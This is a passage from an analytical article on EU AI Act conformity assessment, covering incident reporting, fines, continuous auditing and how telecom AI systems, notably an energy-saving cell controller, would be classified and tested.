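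A provider depends on its customers for much of the data. The company behind the ranking tool can see how it ranks applicants, but only the employers know whom they interviewed and hired. Deployers must monitor the system and tell the provider about problems, but an employer may not notice a pattern that appears only across fifty employers.

The provider must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to:

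- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did. It must generally do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. If necessary, it can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hinder an investigation of the causes. A provider that retrains its system overnight therefore needs a way to pause retraining and keep the old version.

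These deadlines work best for sudden, visible events. Unlawful discrimination by a recruitment tool can also be a serious incident, but rejected applicants rarely know how the tool treated others, so the 15-day period may never start unless someone compares the results.

### False declarations and fines

If a market surveillance authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. That is too short to retrain a biometric system and have it recertified, so a sensible provider will keep the last compliant version ready to reinstall. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system. It can also act on purely formal faults, such as a missing declaration or a wrongly affixed CE marking.

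A provider that declares conformity for a system that doesn't conform has breached its basic duties under the Act and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to notified bodies that neglect certain duties. For incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request from an authority or a notified body, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties within these limits.

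For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger companies. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for a false declaration falls from €15 million to €3 million.

Providers send incident reports to the Commission's AI Office for the systems it supervises. The office can inspect premises, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for non-compliance. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €500,000 a day. Daily penalties may be more effective than a single fine because the total keeps rising until the company complies.

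A fine still requires someone to discover that the declaration is false, and vague requirements give the provider room to argue. An authority can prove that a provider never ran a bias test much more easily than it can prove that a completed test was inadequate.

### What ends the grace period

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Recital 177 of the Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A system that never went through a first assessment has no approved plan for later changes, so even routine retraining could end the exemption if it affects how well the system meets the requirements.

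The exemption also covers new units of the same "type and model", another term that the Act doesn't define. Suppose a company starts selling a recruitment tool to shops in November 2027 and offers a version for hospitals in 2029, with the same name and screens but different training data. The company could argue that the two versions are the same model. An authority should probably reject that argument, since different training data can change which candidates the tool favours, but the Omnibus doesn't settle the matter.

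The grace period gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A provider that fixes a known bias in 2028 may have to put the whole system through a conformity assessment, while a competitor that ignores the same bias can keep selling its system without one. The grace period ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which limits the problem there, but private employers and banks could use an exempt system indefinitely.

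### Supplied models and agents

A provider that builds on another company's model may have its system change suddenly. It should keep to one version of the model where it can, and repeat its tests before switching to a new one. It needs information from the supplier to do this properly, and the Omnibus has somewhat strengthened its position in getting that information.

The duty to agree in writing on information and technical access now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. A more detailed duty also applies when somebody else becomes the provider, for example by turning a general writing assistant into a recruitment tool. The assistant's original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Breaching either duty can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

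The original provider can avoid the more detailed duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many large suppliers will probably include this in their terms. Neither duty explicitly requires a supplier to announce updates in advance, so the provider of the high-risk system should insist on advance notice in the contract.

AI agents can change their behaviour without an update. Nannini and colleagues describe how agents accumulate memories and adjust their plans in response to results. It is unclear when such changes go beyond the adaptation the provider anticipated and become a substantial modification. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour while they run.

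An assessor can't test everything an agent might do. A recruitment agent with 12 tools has 12⁵ = 248,832 possible sequences of five tool calls, counting sequences that repeat a tool. Adding a thirteenth tool increases this to 371,293. The websites, programs and other companies' agents it interacts with can also change after the assessment.

Assessing limits that hold whichever path the agent takes is more practical. The provider could use software that the agent can't alter to restrict it to a closed list of tools and to block every rejection email until a recruiter approves it. The assessor can try to break those limits directly. Adding a tool outside the list would then be an unplanned change, and the provider would have to examine its effect on compliance. These limits give up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but it is hard to see what a certificate would cover if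 the agent could use any tool it found on the internet.

### Continuous assessment

Some engineers want to replace occasional assessments with constant measurement. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets out a method for this. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS played a key role in writing it, according to the institute's own *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

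The provider first collects the requirements that apply to its system. It then identifies the risks, derives measurable requirements from them, and chooses metrics, thresholds and a schedule. Software takes the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. It does this at set intervals, whenever the provider deploys a new model, and in response to events such as data drift. A certification body could receive the results directly and issue a "living certificate", which its own software could renew or revoke. Suppliers could provide results for their components in the same way.

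One of ETSI's invented examples is a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. The metric is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far current data have moved from the training data. For each category of data, one calculates

(current share − training share) × ln(current share / training share)

and adds up the results. In the example, the index reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. The status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider has eight days to retrain the model.

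The same limit could miss a problem in an emergency department. Suppose the ages of its patients change like this:

| Age | Share in training data | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| 65 to 80 | 20% | 28% | 0.027 |
| Over 80 | 10% | 22% | 0.095 |
| **Total** | | | **0.189** |

The share of patients over 80 has more than doubled, but the index is still below 0.20, so the system keeps its status. The index measures only the patients, not the tool's mistakes. Measuring mistakes requires the correct answers, which may arrive days later or never.

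ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't mandate this method. The specification is also not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, although an outside assessor may have to accept them. The assessment excludes any risks the provider decides to accept. In another of ETSI's examples, 0.3% of a customer-service assistant's outputs and log entries contain personal data, or 300 in every 100,000. The assistant still counts as conformant because its developers had set the limit at 0.5%.

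Many requirements are also hard to measure automatically. Software can count how often loan officers override a tool, but it can't determine whether they were right to do so or whether they understood the instructions. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images, but a single proof of concept is little evidence of how it would work across many providers.

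Continuous measurement would still be a clearly better way to check accuracy, drift and similar properties. It would help most under internal control, where there are no outside audits, but providers there also have the least reason to adopt it. If a measurement shows a problem, it creates a record that the provider knew about it, and the provider must then act or risk a fine. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by requiring a few basic measurements from all providers.

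### Product liability

Product liability still applies when the certificate and the CE marking are in order. Nannini and colleagues list the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply alongside the AI Act. National rules implementing the directive are due to cover products, expressly including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Compliance with safety rules is relevant to whether a product is defective, but it doesn't settle the question. If the injured person shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

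The directive also covers defects that arise after sale from software updates, or from a lack of updates needed for safety, if the updates are within the manufacturer's control. The provider of a triage tool that harms a patient in 2029 therefore can't escape liability just because the tool was safe when it was certified in 2027. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination as such.

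## Telecommunications: which systems are covered and how they would be assessed

Mobile operators use AI to run their networks, deal with customers and manage staff. An operator may need a conformity assessment for its recruitment software, as a high-risk system, but not for the software that predicts network traffic across the whole country.

The table sorts some typical systems, mostly following the draft classification guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but the draft was still the latest version in early December. The draft predates the Omnibus, which matters for network control.

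| System | Status under the AI Act | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of network load, sorting of fault reports | Not high-risk | None |
| Detection of intruders in the network | Not high-risk if its only purpose is cybersecurity | None |
| Fire-alarm control in a data centre | High-risk (Annex III, point 2) if the operator is a "critical entity" | Internal control |
| Cell controller that saves energy | Disputed | Internal control if high-risk |
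| Ranking of emergency calls by urgency | High-risk (point 5) | Internal control |
| Credit check before a phone contract | High-risk (point 5) | Internal control |
| Ranking of job applicants | High-risk (point 4) | Internal control |
| Search for a caller's voice in a list of suspected fraudsters | Probably high-risk (point 1) | Notified body, unless the provider has fully applied standards or common specifications |
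| Recognition of customers' emotions from their voices | High-risk (point 1) | Same as for the voice search |
| Voice login that confirms a customer's identity | Not high-risk | None |
| Chatbot that explains tariffs | Not high-risk, but must identify itself as AI | None |

### Customers and callers

Before granting a contract, many operators check whether the customer is likely to pay. An AI system that makes this assessment is high-risk because the European Commission counts telecommunications among the essential private services, along with housing and electricity. A rejected customer can often buy a prepaid card instead, but the draft makes no exception for that. The system is also high-risk if a credit agency runs it and sends the operator only a score.

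Software whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, such as forged identity cards, is exempt even if its output later feeds into the credit check. A tool that mainly predicts whether honest customers will pay doesn't qualify for this exemption, even if the operator calls it "fraud prevention". Software that only sets prices is also exempt, unless it forms one system with the credit check.

Voice analysis in call centres is easy to misclassify. A voice login compares the caller's voice with a recording of one customer, so it only confirms an identity. Searching a database of suspected fraudsters for the caller's voice identifies people without their active involvement, which probably makes it remote biometric identification. Software that infers anger from a customer's tone and then passes the call to a person is emotion recognition, even if the provider calls anger an "attitude".

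Using the same software to infer the emotions of the employee on the call is illegal, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Suppliers to call centres therefore need software that can analyse the customer's side of a conversation without analysing the employee's. Software that reads only the text of a chat uses no biometric data, so it isn't emotion recognition under the Act.

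BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator, tells companies that high-risk AI for network management, automated customer service or fraud detection must meet the Act's requirements. This is correct, but it could be misread to mean that all AI in these areas is high-risk, when most of it isn't.

Telecom operators carry emergency calls, but usually someone else answers them, and the Act treats the two tasks very differently. In the European Commission's draft, software is high-risk if it assigns an urgency level to calls to 112, the European emergency number, or shows the call-taker which waiting calls are life-threatening. This applies even if a person makes the final decision. Software that transcribes calls on a bad line and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate the call.

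Software that only carries emergency calls across the network also falls outside this category. The Commission reasons that it is "not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes", even if it may affect whether the service is available. This exclusion applies only to point 5 of Annex III, so software that controls the network can still be high-risk under point 2.

### Critical digital infrastructure

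Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components for running road traffic, utilities (water, gas, heating and electricity) or critical digital infrastructure. Digital infrastructure includes public telecoms networks and services, internet exchange points, the domain name system, cloud services and data centres.

On the Commission's reading, a mobile network counts as critical under point 2 only if a member state has identified its operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

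This makes classification awkward for providers, which have to classify a system before selling it, while an operator may keep its status as a critical entity confidential. A software company could sell the same product to a national operator, for which it is high-risk, and to a small regional one, for which it isn't, without knowing which is which. The Commission suggests that the provider can comply in any case, or that the operator can require compliance in its tender without revealing its status. This should work for large providers, since their biggest customers will probably all require compliance. It helps less when an operator becomes a critical entity halfway through a ten-year contract.

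The draft's only example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It lists several systems that are not high-risk, including software that handles fault reports, predicts network load or adapts the network to customers' needs.

AI used solely for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The draft's examples are decoys that lure attackers and software that detects unauthorised access. This exclusion is hard to justify by risk alone, because a cyberattack, like a fire, can cut off emergency calls. Legislators presumably relied on cybersecurity law to deal with such systems. The exclusion does not apply to AI in products, where a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

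Companies sometimes hear that AI in critical infrastructure needs a notified body. This is wrong, because systems under point 2 go through internal control.

The Act also requires less transparency for these systems than for most others in Annex III. Providers register them at national level instead of in the EU database, and the right to an explanation of individual decisions under Article 86 doesn't apply. A network system that emergency calls depend on could therefore reach the market without an outsider examining it and without appearing in the EU database.

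### What counts as a safety component

Whether a network system is high-risk depends mainly on whether it counts as a "safety component". Under the 2024 definition, as reproduced by AGORA, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangered the health and safety of persons or property. That definition left "safety function" undefined. In 2026 the European Union added that a component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

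The Omnibus also added two paragraphs to Article 6 on what counts as a safety component. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control that are unrelated to safety. Under Article 6(1b), a system is nevertheless a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

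A provider can therefore decide what its system is for, but the system may still be a safety component because of what could happen if it fails. The European Commission illustrates this with household gas appliances. AI that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, even though its purpose, saving energy, is not a safety function. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

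Under the Commission's draft, failures include wrong outputs, delays and gradual drift as well as complete breakdowns. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and "minor service degradation" is not enough, but a system can endanger people if it "prevents a protective response".

These explanations come from the draft's chapter on products. The chapter on critical infrastructure is narrower. It counts a system only if the system performs a safety function by directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity, and it omits the alternative test based on failure. This is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b), which legislators adopted less than two months later and which isn't limited to products. The Commission should correct the chapter in the final version. Otherwise, providers will have a guideline that is more lenient than the binding law.

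### Radio equipment

Base stations, phones and routers are radio equipment, which is covered by Section A of Annex I. AI in such equipment can be high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component and the Radio Equipment Directive requires a third-party assessment of the product.

Under that directive, manufacturers may always assess the safety of their equipment themselves, even if they don't follow harmonised standards. They need a notified body to assess its use of the radio spectrum unless they have applied harmonised standards. A product's classification under the AI Act doesn't depend on whether its manufacturer has used those standards to avoid the notified body. Before the Omnibus, safety-related AI in almost any radio device could therefore have been high-risk because of a rule about interference.

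The new Article 6(1c) prevents this by disregarding any third-party assessment that a law requires solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. It specifically mentions electromagnetic interference and the distribution of radio spectrum, as long as they don't affect health and safety.

A wireless alarm worn around an older person's neck may use AI to detect falls and call for help. The AI is plainly a safety component, but it is not high-risk under Article 6(1) if the alarm needs a notified body only because of its transmitter. It could still be high-risk if the alarm is also a medical device. Article 6(1c) removes an arbitrary reason for classifying the AI as high-risk, but the better reason, that somebody may lie on the floor all night if the AI fails, is not enough on its own.

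Some radio equipment may still be covered. The Radio Equipment Directive also requires access to emergency services, and the Commission has applied this requirement to smartphones so that they can send a caller's location. A manufacturer that doesn't follow harmonised standards on this point needs a notified body, arguably to protect people's safety. If the phone used AI to calculate the location, that AI could be high-risk. From August 2028, the manufacturer would then follow the procedure in the Radio Equipment Directive, with the additions in Article 43(3) of the AI Act.

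### A controller that switches off mobile cells

Base stations use most of the electricity in a mobile network, and many are almost idle at night. A site usually has several cells. Low-frequency cells provide basic coverage over a wide area, while high-frequency cells add capacity over a smaller one. Suppose a company sells an AI controller that predicts the traffic in each cell, puts a cell to sleep when its neighbours can carry the load, and wakes it when demand returns.

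If the controller misjudges how far the neighbouring cells reach, people in a valley may lose their signal when one of them needs an ambulance. A phone that has lost its own network can normally call 112 over any other available network, but the valley may have no other network, or several operators may share the same mast. A cell that still announces itself but can't connect calls can be even worse than a sleeping one, because phones may stay with it instead of looking for another network.

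Some invented numbers show which failures matter most. Suppose 4,000 cells go to sleep every night, and one time in 100,000 this leaves 500 people without any network for half an hour. Suppose also that each person makes an emergency call once every two years on average, at any time of day. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so:

gaps in coverage per year = 4,000 × 365 / 100,000 ≈ 15

emergency calls per gap = 500 × 0.5 / 17,520 ≈ 0.014

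The controller would then block about one emergency call every five years. But if a faulty update created such a gap at all 4,000 cells on the same night, it would block about 57 calls in half an hour. An assessor should therefore worry more about faults that affect many cells at once than about isolated misjudgements.

### Is the controller high-risk?

A provider could make a respectable case that the high-risk rules don't apply to the controller. Its purpose is to save energy, and the European Commission's draft lists network optimisation among the uses that are not high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" as safety components, and the controller isn't intended to be one. It doesn't protect the network's physical integrity, and putting a cell to sleep doesn't damage it. The direct cause of harm to the caller is a heart attack or a fire, so the controller's link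 to the harm is indirect. Under the draft, providers should also consider backup systems, and other operators' networks are a kind of backup.

The case for the opposite conclusion rests mainly on the Omnibus. The exclusion in Article 6(1a) applies only to systems with no safety-related use, and Article 6(1b) overrides it if a failure would endanger health and safety. The controller closely resembles the AI in the gas appliance, since both exist to save energy and are dangerous only when they go wrong. Cutting off an emergency call also prevents a protective response. In September 2025, a botched firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian operator, blocked hundreds of emergency calls, and authorities linked the outage to deaths. No AI controller was involved, but one that blocked emergency calls would put callers in the same danger.

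The draft's transport and energy examples support arguments both for and against treating the cell controller as high-risk. AI that controls traffic lights is high-risk, partly because a malfunction could delay ambulances, and the cell controller could stop people from calling one. But software that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid is not high-risk, even though, according to the draft, a wrong forecast can affect the grid's stability. Software that detects anomalies in the grid is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if a human operator merely checks its results. The Commission seems to distinguish these cases by how directly the software affects what happens next. By that test, a controller that switches cells off by itself is closer to the traffic-light system than to the forecasting software.

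On balance, the controller should count as high-risk if it can switch off the last cell that covers a place and the operator is a critical entity. The best argument against this relies on the words "intended to be used", but accepting it would leave Article 6(1b) with almost no effect in critical infrastructure, since few providers intend their systems to be dangerous when they fail.

The provider could change the controller's classification by adding a simple rule, outside the AI, that keeps at least one long-range cell switched on in every area regardless of the controller's output. If that rule worked independently, a controller malfunction would slow downloads but not prevent emergency calls, and the controller would probably not be high-risk. The law would thus give the provider a reason to build a safer product, though the product would use somewhat more electricity. If the operator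 later removed the rule to save energy, the operator might become the provider of a high-risk system.

A provider could not avoid the high-risk classification by selling the controller in parts, because the Commission treats components as a single system if the provider has configured them to serve a high-risk purpose together. A traffic forecast would therefore be classified as high-risk along with the switch it controls, even if it looked harmless on its own.

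### The evidence for the controller

If the controller is high-risk, its provider has to show compliance with all the requirements in Section 2, using internal control. The methods for testing transparency, traceability and oversight are the same as for other systems, but an assessor should look for different things in a mobile network.

**Transparency.** The engineers who run the network need to know when not to trust the controller. A statement that "99.99% of traffic is unaffected" could be true and nearly useless, because the places most at risk have little traffic. The instructions should give:

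- how often the controller leaves an area without a network that can carry emergency calls, and for how long;
- how quickly a sleeping cell wakes up;
- the conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as a festival, a storm, a power cut at a neighbouring mast or an outdated coverage map.

The assessor can check the figures by putting cells to sleep at a random sample of sites and measuring the signal with test phones, including indoors and at the edges of the area. They should use a separate channel or test number to avoid burdening the emergency services. They can then ask engineers who have read the instructions what the controller will do if the mast next to a sleeping cell loses power.

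To make each command traceable, the log should record the time, the cell, the software version, the traffic forecast, the state of the neighbouring cells and whether the cell carried it out. The assessor can pick commands at random and ask the provider to reconstruct them.

This would show why a cell was in sleep mode, but not whether anybody was harmed. A phone without a signal can't report a failed call to the network, so the log could show no failures on a night when people couldn't reach an ambulance. Evidence of lost calls has to come from elsewhere. The operator could leave test phones at vulnerable places, ask other operators how many of its customers made emergency calls over their networks, and compare complaints received by the emergency services with the log. Hourly counts for each cell would usually be enough, so the operator wouldn't need to collect data on anybody's movements.

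**Human oversight.** The engineer must be able to see where no cell is awake. Article 14 doesn't require them to approve every command, which would be impossible at 4,000 a night. The assessor should press the stop button and time how long it takes until every cell is working again. They should also cut the connection between the controller and the cells and check that the cells wake by themselves, because the stop signal can't reach them without that connection.

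The assessor can test the engineers by planting errors in a simulated copy of the network, such as a neighbouring mast that appears on the coverage map but no longer exists. The record should show how many errors the engineers noticed, how quickly, and how often they woke cells unnecessarily. Missing a coverage gap is much worse than waking a cell unnecessarily, because it may lead to a death rather than a little wasted electricity. The operator therefore needs an eager overseer, even though such an overseer did more harm than good with the loan tool when all mistakes counted equally.

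Finally, the provider should show that it releases new versions in stages. If the faulty update in the example had gone to 1% of the cells first, it would have blocked about 0.6 calls on average instead of 57.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

An attacker could feed the controller false traffic figures so that it puts busy cells to sleep. Article 15 of the AI Act requires protection against such attacks. The provider may be able to demonstrate this protection through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU. That law's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems.

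Under the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Those conditions are that the product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, and that the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. The European Union added Article 42(3) to make an existing rule more visible, without changing its effect.

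The condition about the declaration is important for AI because a manufacturer can patch every known vulnerability in its software and still have a model that produces wrong outputs when given false data. The declaration therefore has to cover both the software and the model. The rest of Article 15 still applies under this rule, since a perfectly secure controller could still switch off the wrong cells.

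The Cyber Resilience Act can require an outside assessor where the AI Act doesn't. It classes network management systems as "important products", whose manufacturers need a third-party cybersecurity assessment unless they have applied suitable harmonised standards, common specifications or a certification scheme. This holds even if the product is also a high-risk AI system assessed under internal control. If the cell controller counts as a network management system, a notified body might therefore examine whether attackers can get in, while the provider alone judges whether the controller leaves people unable to call an ambulance. This overlap may explain some of the confusion about notified bodies and critical infrastructure. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that reach the market, so it would not apply to a controller that an operator builds only for its own network.

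### Cybersecurity certificates and NIS2

An EU cybersecurity certificate is another way to show compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, within the limits that Article 42 sets. The first certification scheme, EUCC, has operated since 2025 and uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. EUCC suits a chip that stays the same for years better than a controller that its provider retrains every month.

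In 2021, the Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to prepare a certification scheme for 5G, but the scheme was still unfinished in 2025. In the meantime, many equipment makers use NESAS, a scheme from the mobile industry. Its auditors examine how a manufacturer develops its products, and laboratories test the network equipment. An operator can reasonably ask for the results when it buys a base station, but they don't create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act and provide little information about how an AI model behaves.

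NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies to the operator as an organisation, so complying with it does not prove that a particular AI system meets Article 15. The operator must manage the risks to its network, including those from suppliers, and send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Member states can also use NIS2 to require operators to buy products with EU cybersecurity certificates, which are otherwise voluntary.

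NIS2 also fills a gap in the AI Act's rules on reporting incidents. Under the AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. If the controller switches off a region's cells for two hours and they then come back on, the disruption has been reversed, so the controller's provider wouldn't have to report it unless the outage had other serious consequences, such as a death. The operator might still have to report it under NIS2, which covers technical failures as well as attacks.

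### Telecoms regulators and ETSI

The AI Act gives telecoms regulators no automatic role, because each member state chooses its own authorities. Some states have chosen their telecoms regulators because they already employ engineers and inspect equipment. The German government's bill, for example, made the telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the main market surveillance authority for AI. Regulators also explain the law to companies. In *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, sets out the new deadlines and which systems the Commission's AI Office will supervise.

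A regulator without powers under the AI Act can still investigate the cell controller. EU telecoms law requires operators that offer voice services to take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services. This duty applies whether or not the controller is high-risk, which makes the dispute over classification less important to operators. But it doesn't oblige the software company to produce technical documentation or test results. Classifying the controller as high-risk would give the operator this evidence before it switches the controller on.

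ETSI, which wrote the specification for continuous auditing, is best known for its telecoms standards. Its influence on AI in telecoms is mostly indirect, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the harmonised standards for the AI Act. ETSI writes many of the harmonised standards for radio equipment, and it is working on standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, including one for network management systems. If that standard is ready in time, the provider of the cell controller could apply it and avoid a third-party assessment of cybersecurity. In 2025 ETSI also published basic cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, which cover threats such as manipulated training data. They are a sensible checklist for the controller, but following them gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

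### India's fairness standard

Certification schemes specific to AI in telecoms are rare. The best-known candidate is a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, published in 2023 by India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body within the government's telecoms department. The assessor judges how great the risk of bias is, then chooses fairness metrics and thresholds, then tests the system. A developer can rate its own system or hire an independent auditor, so a buyer needs to ask which was done. It is unclear how many systems have received a rating.

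Despite its origin, the standard isn't limited to telecoms. Among an operator's systems, it would be most useful for the credit check. An assessor could test whether the check rejects reliable customers more often if they are women or live in poor districts. In the EU, a good result would be useful evidence for the provider's technical documentation but would have no special legal status.

The standard would be harder to apply to the cell controller, which doesn't judge individuals. The controller can still treat people unequally, because it saves the most energy where few people live. An assessor would have to compare places instead of customers, for example by measuring how often villages and city districts lose their last working cell.
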